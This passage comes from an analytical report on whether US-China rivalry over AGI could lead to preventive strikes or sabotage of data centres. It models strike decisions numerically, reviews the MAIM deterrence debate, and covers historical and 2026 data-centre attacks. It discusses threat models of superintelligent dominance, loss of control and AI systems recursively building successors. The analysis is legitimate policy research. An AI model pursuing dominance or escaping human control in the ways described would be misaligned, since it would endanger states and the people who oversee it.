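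States can do more than choose between two speeds of AI development. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, models the United States and China with sabotage as an option. In the model, cooperation yields the most economic growth, but the two states end up sabotaging each other. Repeating the game can support restraint in the model by Abraham and colleagues, but in Root's it makes the competition worse, as does the prospect of destabilising new weapons or a preemptive strike. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds shared risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse or misaligned AI.

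## How misjudged valuations can lead to a preventive attack

A state that expects to lose the race to AGI can attack its rival's programme instead of speeding up its own. It might bomb data centres, cut their power, or use a cyberattack to corrupt a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. Most models of AI races leave this option out. A government deciding whether to race mainly needs to know whether its rival will accelerate, but one considering an attack also has to guess what the rival would do with a lead and how hard it would hit back.

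### Why states fight when a bargain would suit both

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is nearly always some peaceful division that both would prefer. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fail to find it. Suppose two states, X and Y, dispute something worth 100. X has a 60 percent chance of winning a war over it, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. X then expects 50 from a war and Y expects 30, so any split that gives X between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting.

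Fearon found essentially two reasons why rational states might still fight. One is that states have private information and a motive to misrepresent it. Suppose Y expects to gain 40 from a war before costs, and the war would cost it 10. If X wrongly believes the cost would be 30, it will think Y would settle for anything above 10, and may offer it 15. Y expects a net gain of 30 from fighting, so it refuses. Y cannot easily prevent this by announcing its real costs, because a state with high costs would make the same announcement to get a better offer.

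The other reason is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it. This can lead to war even between states that know everything about each other. Fearon classified preventive war as a commitment problem. A declining state attacks because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept once its rival had grown stronger, and the rival cannot credibly promise to be generous then.

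Later formal work on commitment problems showed that the speed of the decline matters as well as its size. Suppose X and Y share 100 a year for ten years, and a war would destroy a fifth of whatever remained and give the rest to the winner. X has a 60 percent chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 480 to it. Two kinds of decline have very different results:

- **A sudden shift.** Y is about to make a breakthrough that will cut X's chance of winning to 20 percent next year. Y can give X at most 100 this year. After that, Y need offer only what X could get by fighting, which is 144 over the remaining nine years. Waiting is worth at most 244, so X attacks.
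- **A gradual shift.** X's chance of winning falls by four percentage points a year. X can take up to 100 this year and still have the option of a war worth 403 next year. Waiting is worth up to 503, so X waits, and the same sum favours waiting in every later year.

In the sudden case, a steady 55 a year for X would have left both sides better off than war, but Y could not commit to keep providing it. Peace breaks down when the declining state loses more from one period's shift in power than its rival can hand over in that period. People who expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems quickly build better successors, are predicting this kind of sudden shift. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to the approach of superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as the more serious.

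Misjudged valuations belong to the private-information route, because a government that overestimates a rival's wish to dominate, or underestimates its readiness to fight, lacks information that the rival has. Better intelligence or a convincing signal could in principle supply that information, but only about the rival's present aims. Even if American officials learned for certain that China's leaders had no wish to dominate, they still would not know what those leaders or their successors would want once they had AGI. Chinese officials have the same problem with the United States, where an election can replace the whole government. Rendall and colleagues note that AGI might one day help countries make binding commitments, but this would come too late for a state worried about the transition to AGI.

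### When a strike looks worthwhile

A rough condition shows how these guesses combine. Suppose a state is considering a single strike on a rival's AI programme and makes the following estimates (the numbers are invented):

| Symbol | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chance that the strike works | 0.4 |
| p | Chance that the rival would otherwise get a decisive lead | 0.3 |
| t | Chance that the rival would use that lead to dominate | 0.5 |
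| L | Loss from being dominated | 100 |
| k | Cost of carrying out the strike | 1 |
| r | Chance of heavy retaliation | 0.2 |
| H | Harm from heavy retaliation | 50 |

Striking is worthwhile if

s × p × t × L > k + r × H

The left side is the loss that the state expects a strike to avert, and the right side is what it expects the strike to cost. With these estimates the sides are 6 and 11, so the state holds back. Changing its view of the rival gives these results:

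| View of the rival | Loss averted | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 6 | 11 | Hold back |
| More ambitious (t = 0.9) | 10.8 | 11 | Hold back |
| Less resolute (r = 0.05) | 6 | 3.5 | Strike |
| More ambitious and very slightly less resolute (t = 0.9, r = 0.19) | 10.8 | 10.5 | Strike |

Overrating a rival's ambition and underrating its resolve are separate errors. With the other estimates fixed, the estimate of ambition (t) would have to pass 0.92 to justify a strike, whereas any estimate of resolve (r) below 0.1 would be enough. Overrating ambition can still do harm by bringing the state so close to the threshold that a one-point error about retaliation determines whether it strikes.

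How much the rival values leadership affects both sides of the condition. A rival that badly wants to lead will put more into its programme, which raises p, and will probably fight harder to protect it, which raises r. If p rises to 0.5 and r to 0.3, the sides are 10 and 16, and the state is further from striking than before. Simply overestimating how much a rival values leadership may therefore make an attack less likely. The dangerous belief is that the rival is eager to dominate others but likely to back down under attack.

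Underestimating a rival's valuation can also lead to an attack. Suppose the state instead considers a cyberattack, which costs less (k = 0.5) but is less likely to work (s = 0.2). It assumes that the rival does not value its AI programme enough to retaliate heavily over a cyberattack, and sets r at 0.03. The expected benefit is then 3 and the expected cost is 2, so it attacks. If the rival in fact regards the programme as essential to its survival, and the true r is 0.15, the expected cost is 8 and the attack has an expected net loss of 5 rather than a gain of 1.

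The condition also shows why correcting a misjudgement may not prevent an attack. With r at 0.05, the state strikes if t is above about 0.29. Suppose it correctly learns that the rival's present leaders have only a 10 percent chance of using a lead to dominate. If it also sees an even chance that successors will be in charge by the time the rival has a lead, and thinks they would be 60 percent likely to use it to dominate, t is 0.35 and the state strikes anyway, because the present leaders cannot bind their successors.

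This calculation simplifies real decisions. A strike may only delay a programme, and if the delay averts half the loss, the left side halves. An attack could also make a security-seeking rival ambitious, since a state that has lost its data centres has a new reason to want control over the attacker. L should measure the loss relative to the attacker's best alternative, such as racing harder, stealing the technology or strengthening its defences, so a state with good alternatives will set L well below 100.

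### Whether AGI could threaten a nuclear power

The largest disagreement is about L, the loss from being dominated. Fearon argues, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI. If so, a country with well-protected nuclear weapons that came second would lose markets, influence and perhaps some conventional battles, but keep its independence. If that makes L 15 instead of 100, the left side of the condition falls from 6 to 0.9, which is less than the cost of carrying out the strike alone. Even if the state were certain that its rival wanted to dominate, striking would make sense only if it put the chance of heavy retaliation below 2 percent.

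An essay from Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* supports Fearon with a different argument. War is so competitive that armed forces already adapt in ways that leave even a perfect intelligence few easy victories, so the military advantage of being first is uncertain and easy to overstate. Fearon is more worried that AGI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction or undermine a society through mass manipulation. Bombing the leading laboratory would do little about that danger because it comes from many people having the technology.

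The main reply is that leaders might attack even if Fearon is right. Mueller accepts that a disarming strike by AGI may be a technical fantasy but argues that fear of one could still drive preventive action. Brundage similarly warns that a government which thinks its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent may feel an "imperative to strike first". Such a government would still have its deterrent but expect to lose it soon, so it would think it had little time left to act.

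Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, add several ways in which AI could make such fears harder to settle. Officials can count aircraft and missiles but have no comparable way to measure AI capability, and tests of AI systems are often inaccurate. A secret cyberattack could leave a government confident in systems that its adversary has already compromised. Both sides might then enter a war expecting to win. Weaker states that are losing ground might also hand launch decisions to machines, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Rendall and colleagues conclude that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

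These replies mostly leave Fearon's technical case intact. They depend on a prediction that leaders will not believe it, or will not trust it when the stakes seem highest. That prediction is uncertain, because nuclear planners have spent decades considering how a first strike could fail and might well be the officials hardest to persuade that an AI had solved the problem. Fearon's argument also offers little reassurance to a state with no nuclear weapons, or with a small arsenal that is easy to find. For such a state, L could be large whatever its leaders thought about the technology.

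### How likely an attack is

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined the political effects of rapid progress towards AGI, leaving aside whether AGI is technically possible. They built a framework of variables that affect the pressure for preventive war and applied it to three scenarios. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but found that a state would be more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting it first.

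The strike condition suggests one reason. Before anyone has built AGI, states are guessing about whether it will work. A state that has built it knows that it works, and so may be more confident that a rival close behind would soon gain dangerous capabilities too. It may also expect its own AGI to help it attack effectively and limit retaliation. If s and p are both 0.6 and r is 0.05, with the other estimates as before, the two sides of the condition are 18 and 3.5.

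This finding suggests that a fast follower is at risk of a preventive attack. Even if China were content to let the United States reach AGI first and then copy it, China would become the main threat to the American monopoly as soon as it began to catch up. If the American government mistook copying for a bid to dominate, it could attack a state that had never tried to be first.

The later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, led the newsletter Import AI to conclude that AI competition makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Import AI called this a trap for anyone who advises governments, because explaining to officials how much AGI could change the world might raise the chance that one of them orders an attack, while keeping quiet would leave them unprepared. It thought the common view that governments should know is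 less secure than it looks. In the condition, a warning that AGI will be powerful raises L and often p. A warning that AGI is hard to control need not have the same effect, because it also gives a government reasons to slow its own programme and to doubt that any state could use AGI to dominate.

Other analysts doubt that strikes would work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It also expresses doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war, since there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. These points support a low s and a p that nobody can estimate with confidence. The argument would be weaker if the decisive work took place at a few very large sites. Whether the threat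 of sabotage could restrain a rival over time is a separate question from whether a single attack would be worthwhile.

A state can also reduce its own temptation to strike. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should concentrate on surviving the arrival of AGI, whoever builds it first. They recommend making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's new military capabilities. If this worked, American leaders would have less to fear from coming second, which would lower L. An attack on American AI would also be less likely to succeed, which would lower s for other states. One advantage of the strategy is that it doesn't depend on guessing correctly what China wants.

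### Strikes on data centres enter the public debate

In an August 2026 report for CNAS, Jacob Stokes raised the possibility of attacking Chinese data centres. The report assumes for the sake of analysis that AGI is imminent or already exists, and examines the choices facing the US and China as each approaches it. It recommends that US officials rehearse a scenario in which Washington must decide when and how to intervene against a Chinese AGI programme, and that they prepare to copy or steal the technology if China develops it first. It also calls for diplomatic channels with China on AI, which the two countries' leaders had asked their officials to set up after meeting in Beijing in May.

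Press coverage concentrated on the use of force. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quoted Stokes as writing that a "laggard state" might sabotage the leader's systems by infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Stokes also considered bombing data centres with conventional weapons. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, a French report, includes his warning that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. His ranking of the options therefore depends largely on r, the chance of heavy retaliation. His hope that cyberattacks would not provoke it is reasonable if Beijing regards its AI programme as one industry among many, but much less so if Beijing thinks its security depends on the programme.

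Chinese coverage presented this as a proposal to attack. The headline of 观察者网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), published on the news site Guancha, means roughly "'Extremely reckless': US think tank actually proposes attacking Chinese data centres". The accusation of recklessness came from an American, William Hartung of the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, who warned of a shooting war between two nuclear powers. A fuller article on a Chinese-language site in Canada, 华侨网's *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), acknowledged that a think-tank report is not a US government decision, but argued that discussing strikes so openly poisons the atmosphere and that competition in technology is no reason to go to war. It also reported Stokes's suggestion that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such action.

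A third item, 看看新闻全球眼's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), quoted Peng Jiahao, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. Its headline attributed the talk of strikes to American desperation.

None of this is an official Chinese position, and a few articles cannot show what Chinese leaders concluded. The reaction does show how easily contingency planning can look like intent. A Chinese official who believed the headline about desperation would raise his estimate of how much Washington wanted the lead and what it would risk to keep it. He might then recommend dispersing or hiding data centres, which would make it harder for Americans to tell how close China was to AGI. Even a neutral summary can make a proposal sound more aggressive. The OECD's AI incident database entry, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, used a machine-written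 description that mentioned criticism of the proposal as reckless but left out Stokes's own warnings about war.

By then, armed forces had attacked data centres. In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. An article from Georgia Tech describes a missile strike on 11 March, apparently by American or Israeli forces, on state-run Bank Sepah's data centre in Tehran. It also reports that Iranian state media claimed Iran had attacked an Oracle data centre in Dubai on 2 April. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had threatened the Stargate AI data centre in the Emirates if American forces bombed Iran's electricity grid.

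These attacks show that an ordinary military campaign can reach data centres and that governments regard them as acceptable targets, but they are weak evidence that a state would start a war to prevent AGI. The war had already begun, and the attackers seem to have wanted to harm their enemies or, in the Bank Sepah case, to interrupt payments to the Revolutionary Guards. The Emirates and Bahrain also have no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* predicts that more adversaries will see such sites as a way to harm rivals, which is a different motive from stopping a technology.

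### What people do in exercises

No government has yet had to decide whether to attack a rival that seemed close to AGI, so researchers have asked people to act out the decision. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots, in which participants advised the US president in a meeting led by a simulated national security adviser. They first received intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asked for government support after passing a performance threshold that it said amounted to AGI.

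Participants reacted differently to the same intelligence. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. They also more seriously considered options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Participants who worried more about the safety of AGI were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Many wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether the advantage from AGI would last.

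The exercise presented China's decision to race as a reported fact. Players could question whether a 12-month timetable was realistic, but they did not have to infer from ambiguous evidence whether China wanted to lead. They disagreed mostly about p and L in the strike condition, which are what the technology could do and how bad it would be to come second. Six runs also cannot show that beliefs about the first-mover advantage caused the aggressive advice, since people with hawkish views may be more inclined to believe in that advantage.

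In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, players represent governments and companies that choose what to develop and how to deal with each other. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played over four years. It reports that races were destabilising, that players often reached international agreements which then proved fragile, and that cybersecurity strongly affected how the games went. These findings are the facilitators' impressions of games in which nobody faced real retaliation, so they are better evidence of which options occur to people than of how often governments would use them.

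### The debate over China's first bomb

American officials considered a preventive attack on China's nuclear weapons programme in 1963 and 1964, while China was building its first bomb. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the debate from declassified documents. President Kennedy thought that a nuclear-armed China would be extremely dangerous, and his officials studied air strikes, covert sabotage and a raid by Chinese Nationalist troops from Taiwan. In July 1963, he had his envoy Averell Harriman ask whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

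By 1964 nobody in Washington doubted that China would build a nuclear weapon, so p was close to 1 and the debate was about the other terms. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power much. He expected that China would probably use the weapons only if it was seriously attacked, because it would be so exposed to American retaliation. These conclusions amounted to a low t and a modest L. Johnson also thought that a strike would delay China by only a few years, and that American intelligence might not have found all the relevant plants.

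Events supported his doubts about the intelligence. According to an official estimate in August 1964, China would probably test its first bomb after the end of the year, but it did so on 16 October. American analysts had expected the device to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so destroying the suspected plutonium reactor would not have stopped the test.

In September, President Johnson and his senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. But if the two countries began fighting over something else, the United States would seriously consider striking the nuclear sites. A war that begins for other reasons removes much of the deterrent to a preventive strike, because the attacker already faces retaliation. The same could apply to Chinese data centres in a war over Taiwan.

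Later events matched Robert Johnson's reading of China better than Kennedy's. China did not become much more aggressive towards the United States after it acquired the bomb, and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. Officials who had wanted to strike because they expected nuclear weapons to embolden Beijing had probably overestimated t, although one outcome does not prove that the risk was small.

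The case also suggests that the threshold for a preventive attack on a major country is high. American leaders held back even though the United States had an overwhelming nuclear advantage and China could not hit American cities, which made r × H lower than it would be today. However, a first atomic bomb did not give its owner the kind of lead that some people expect from AGI. China also needed years to turn one successful test into a usable arsenal, and Washington could keep reconsidering as the threat grew. This was close to the gradual shift in which waiting is the better choice. An American president who believed that a Chinese system would become superintelligent within months might not expect a second chance to decide.

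## Whether threats of sabotage can restrain a rival

A state that fears a rival's breakthrough can also threaten sabotage in advance and hope never to carry it out. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a surprise attack. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, every state expects rivals to sabotage any aggressive bid to dominate through AI, so nobody makes one. The paper presents MAIM both as a forecast of how great powers will behave by default and as a policy for making that behaviour less dangerous.

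### What the threat depends on

To deter a rival's bid for dominance, states must first be able to see it coming. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that training the best models takes data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, and that most laboratories guard their secrets poorly. Hendrycks and Khoja most want states to watch for an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to react.

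Rivals must also be able to disrupt the project. Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the options as an escalation ladder, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

Rivals must also be willing to use these options, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe two motives for doing so. A state with sole control of superintelligence might neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons, and no promise of good behaviour would reassure them. That state might also lose control of the system, which would threaten everyone. A government that mainly fears loss of control has the same reason to stop a security-seeking rival as an ambitious one, so mistaking one for the other would matter less.

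Finally, the bidder has to expect all this and hold back. Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote in Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that the United States must make its threat clear for deterrence to work. But a bidder can believe the threat and still go ahead if it wants the prize enough.

### How strong the threat has to be

Let V be what a state gains if its bid succeeds, compared with holding back. Let m be the chance, as the state sees it, that a rival carries out sabotage and that the sabotage works, and let D be what the state then loses, again compared with holding back. Racing has an average payoff of (1 − m)V − mD, which is positive when

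m < V/(V + D)

With D at 10, a state with a V of 10 races only if m is below 0.5, so a threat of 0.6 deters it. A state with a V of 50 races whenever m is below 0.83, so the same threat fails. The table shows what happens when a government guesses the rival's V and makes a threat to match (the numbers are invented):

| | Rival's V is really 10 | Rival's V is really 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Government believes 10 and threatens with m = 0.6 | Rival holds back | Rival races |
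| Government believes 50 and threatens with m = 0.9 | Rival holds back, but the milder threat was enough | Rival holds back |

A government that underrates how much its rival values AI leadership can choose a threat too mild to deter it. The rival with a V of 50 expects to gain 14 from racing against the milder threat, so it races. The government must then either carry out an attack it had only meant to threaten or reveal that the threat was empty.

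Overestimating the rival's V looks harmless in the table because the model leaves out what a state must do to make a stronger threat. Raising m from 0.6 to 0.9 might mean planting malicious software in the rival's power grid or moving missiles within range. The state could instead keep m at 0.6 and raise D, but D would have to exceed 33 to deter a rival with a V of 50. Either step could convince a rival with little interest in dominance that trailing such a hostile state would be dangerous, and so raise its V.

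V also depends on what the rival expects if it holds back. The security-seeking state scored earlier valued a tie at 9 points out of 10. If the state making the threat keeps racing, holding back means trailing, so V is 10 and the threat has to reach 0.5. If both states accept the same limit, holding back means a tie, so V falls to 1 and a threat of about 0.1 is enough. For the ambitious state, which valued a tie at only 1, the required threat barely changes, from 0.5 to 0.47. A threat is therefore much more effective against a security-seeking rival if the state making it also accepts the limit. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of the philosophers who later wrote with Rendall, defends MAIM partly because it would slow both sides, whereas a race speeds both up.

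The chance m is the product of the chances that the rival notices the bid, that it decides to act, and that its attack works. If each is 0.85, m is about 0.61. Deterring a state with a V of 50 would require each to be above 0.94. Most criticism of MAIM gives reasons to think at least one of the three is low.

### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that states can observe each other well enough. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, a magazine Hendrycks edits, argues that counting chips and data centres can miss progress that comes from better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said that DeepSeek's R1 model had surprised them in January 2025. Overestimating a rival could be just as serious. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake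 this for a sprint to superintelligence, and sabotage it. A state could also spread false information to make its own programme look backward, and spies who monitor a rival's progress can just as easily steal its methods.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, finds this circular in *Refining MAIM* (2025). A state cannot credibly threaten to punish violations it can't detect, yet under MAIM the threat is supposed to secure the inspections needed to detect them. Espionage might be good enough to start the process, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, but mistakes would then be most likely in the early years.

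Even a state that could observe its rival perfectly would need to know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while a state can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursion is a usable red line and that deterrence does not need precise ones. For example, American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

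The comparison with a blackout offers limited reassurance, because a blackout is a single event that everyone would recognise, while the share of research done by AI can rise smoothly for years. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the early stages of an intelligence explosion may already be under way, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. If so, laboratories are already moving towards the proposed line, and no government has publicly announced where it lies.

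MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. This line would be easier to monitor, but states would lose more by respecting it. A state that wanted computing power for its factories and hospitals would have to give that up too, so its V would rise even if it had no interest in superintelligence. More states would therefore have a reason to cross the line.

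States may also not dare to sabotage a nuclear power. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to that of nuclear war. American leaders might also assume that a Chinese threat was a bluff. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, mentions China's long record of "final warnings" that came to nothing. MAIM would also require governments to change their view that training an AI model is normal and firing missiles at a data centre is outrageous.

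Hendrycks and Khoja think governments would come to accept Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), just as they came to accept mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also argue that critics mistake MAIM for a threat of retaliation, when its purpose is to stop a rival's AI project. It can therefore deter a rival even if nobody proves who did the damage. Military cyber units already prepare to disrupt their rivals' technology, and a state could show it is serious by starting with mild attacks.

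*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites three precedents for sabotage: Allied operations against Nazi Germany's atomic programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases show that governments will sabotage a weapons programme they fear. But none of the targets could have answered with a nuclear strike on the saboteur's homeland, so the cases are weak evidence of what the United States and China would do to each other.

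The sabotage that a state could most credibly threaten, such as covert cyberattacks, also tends to be the least likely to stop a project for long. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if laboratories became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the result would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that others would see as a serious escalation. Frelinger and Mueller recommend nearly the opposite, because in their strategy a resilient AI industry removes the temptation to attack. The two sides disagree about whether a rival that cannot sabotage a project will accept this or escalate.

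Critics also expect targets to recover with little loss. MIRI points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to a saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment program, probably damaged only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the simulation exercises in MIRI's essay, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, and both continued at a slower pace.

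In the model, if a sabotaged project still yields half its original value after a delay, a state with V = 10 and D = 10 races whenever m is below 0.67 instead of 0.5, so a threat of m = 0.6 no longer deters it.

The attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf are some evidence that data centres are hard to restore after sabotage. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported in mid-September that the sites in the Emirates and Bahrain were still offline, months after Iran had hit them. According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, Amazon had offered no timetable for restoring them, and the Emirates was considering underground data centres. But a government that thought its survival depended on a project would rebuild faster than a company that could use other sites. Iran was also trying to cause economic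 pain, according to Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), rather than to stop a bid for superintelligence.

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raised a more basic problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that halts its programme to avoid sabotage loses roughly as much as it would have lost to sabotage. In the model, D is then close to zero, so the threshold V/(V + D) is close to 1 for every state, however little it values success, and only a near-certain threat would work.

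Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can be useful even if the rival keeps going, because the rival must spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and its refusal to negotiate reveals its intentions. Their stronger reply is to aim threats at especially dangerous methods such as recursion. A state that gives up only recursion keeps the rest of its AI industry, while one that attempts it might lose much more, so D is no longer near zero. The threat then depends on rivals being able to tell recursion from ordinary research, and recursion is hard to observe.

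The remaining objection is that MAIM would push states to act too early. A government that expects its rival to attack once it looks close to superintelligence might attack first. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could then prevent the attack, so the threat gives states a reason to move quickly and in secret.

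Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from racing itself, and that a ladder of small, clearly explained steps is safer than unplanned attacks. Whether they are right depends partly on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr, who prefers formal commitments not to attack, expects many gradual and uneven advances, with no single moment when one state could take control. If he is right, states have less to gain from a bid for control and less reason to threaten each other over one. Delaney says that a very fast breakthrough would be over before China noticed, while a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive lead, so MAIM makes most sense for a breakthrough that takes months or years.

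### If each side knew what the other wanted

If governments knew exactly how much their rivals valued AI leadership, they would avoid the mistakes in the table, because each could choose a threat just strong enough to restrain its rival. This knowledge would help with some of the other problems but have no effect on several.

Observation would be easier if analysts knew how much the rival valued dominance. Suppose a suspicious pattern of chip purchases appears in 80 percent of real bids for dominance and 20 percent of ordinary cloud expansions. An analyst who thought a bid 50 percent likely would raise that estimate to 80 percent after seeing the purchases. An analyst who knew that the rival had little to gain from a bid, and so started at 5 percent, would raise it only to about 17 percent. Still, knowing that a rival badly wanted to dominate would not reveal whether a given data centre was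 running a recursion.

Better information about a rival could make its threats of sabotage more credible or less. A state that knew how much its rival feared domination, and how much retaliation the rival would risk, could work out whether it would carry out its threat. The state would see through bluffs and believe sincere threats. But many threats work because the target isn't sure whether they will be carried out. If the threatening state expected to lose more from sabotage than it gained, a fully informed target would know this and race.

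Most of the critics' objections to MAIM would stand even if governments understood each other perfectly. There would still be no clear threshold, recovery would still be cheap, and halting a programme would still be similar to losing it. Better knowledge would partly relieve the pressure to act early, because no government would attack out of a mistaken belief about its rival's present aims, but it could still worry about what later leaders would do with a lead. Misjudging how much a rival values AI leadership is a separate problem that could make MAIM fail even if states solved the technical ones.

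Delaney assigns probabilities to the forecast, assuming that the United States leads and China sabotages. He gives about a 70 percent chance that China will expect a unilateral American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that its sabotage will delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three happen is therefore about 25 percent. The same figures imply about a 17 percent chance that Chinese sabotage causes the delay but the United States does not back down.

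The last step, American retreat after sabotage, depends heavily on how much Americans value dominance. Delaney thinks the public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war, but he accepts that hawkish leaders might prevail. If the true chance of backing down were 30 percent, the chance of a successful MAIM would fall to about 13 percent, and the chance of sabotage without American retreat would rise to about 29 percent. If the Chinese government also overestimated the chance of retreat, it would find out only after attacking.

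### Why nuclear deterrence tolerated wrong guesses

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction. Nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, which made striking first pointless, whereas MAIM requires states to be ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two differ in structure. They compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme and hope only that MAIM will last for some years, until states can verify each other's restraint.

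The two systems also differ in how much they depend on guessing what a rival values. During the Cold War, each superpower could be confident that the other valued the survival of its people and its state more than nearly anything it could gain by attacking. American planners argued about whether Soviet leaders cared more about their cities or their own hold on power, but a large nuclear retaliation would have threatened both. Planners could therefore be badly wrong about how much Soviet leaders valued a particular gain and still deter a nuclear attack.

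Rearranging the condition for racing shows that a threat deters every state whose V is below mD/(1 − m). With m at 0.6 and D at 10, that limit is 15, so a state that mistakes a rival's V of 20 for 10 would wrongly expect its threat to work. If nuclear retaliation has a 95 percent chance of succeeding and would do 1,000 in damage to the attacker, the limit is 19,000, and hardly any plausible error about the rival's V would matter. Tan derives a similar formula for a nuclear first strike, in which the prize needed to justify attacking grows with the damage from retaliation and with its reliability. Tan argues that an AGI race has no equivalent deterrent, because the winner would dominate so completely that the loser could not retaliate. This assumes that AGI would defeat nuclear weapons, which Fearon disputes.

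Nuclear deterrence was less dependable when the stakes were smaller than national survival and harder to judge. In 1962, the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba despite American nuclear superiority, and each government had to guess how much the other would risk over the island. AI leadership poses a similar problem, because outsiders cannot easily tell how much it is worth to a rival.

The public signals from Washington and Beijing also differ. Mazarr reports that, by most accounts, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching, while Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If each government took the other's signals at face value, Chinese planners might conclude that only a very severe threat would restrain the United States, and American planners might conclude that a mild one would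 restrain China. Either conclusion could be wrong, and the government making the threat might not find out until its rival has already decided to race.

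## Why governments misread each other's stakes

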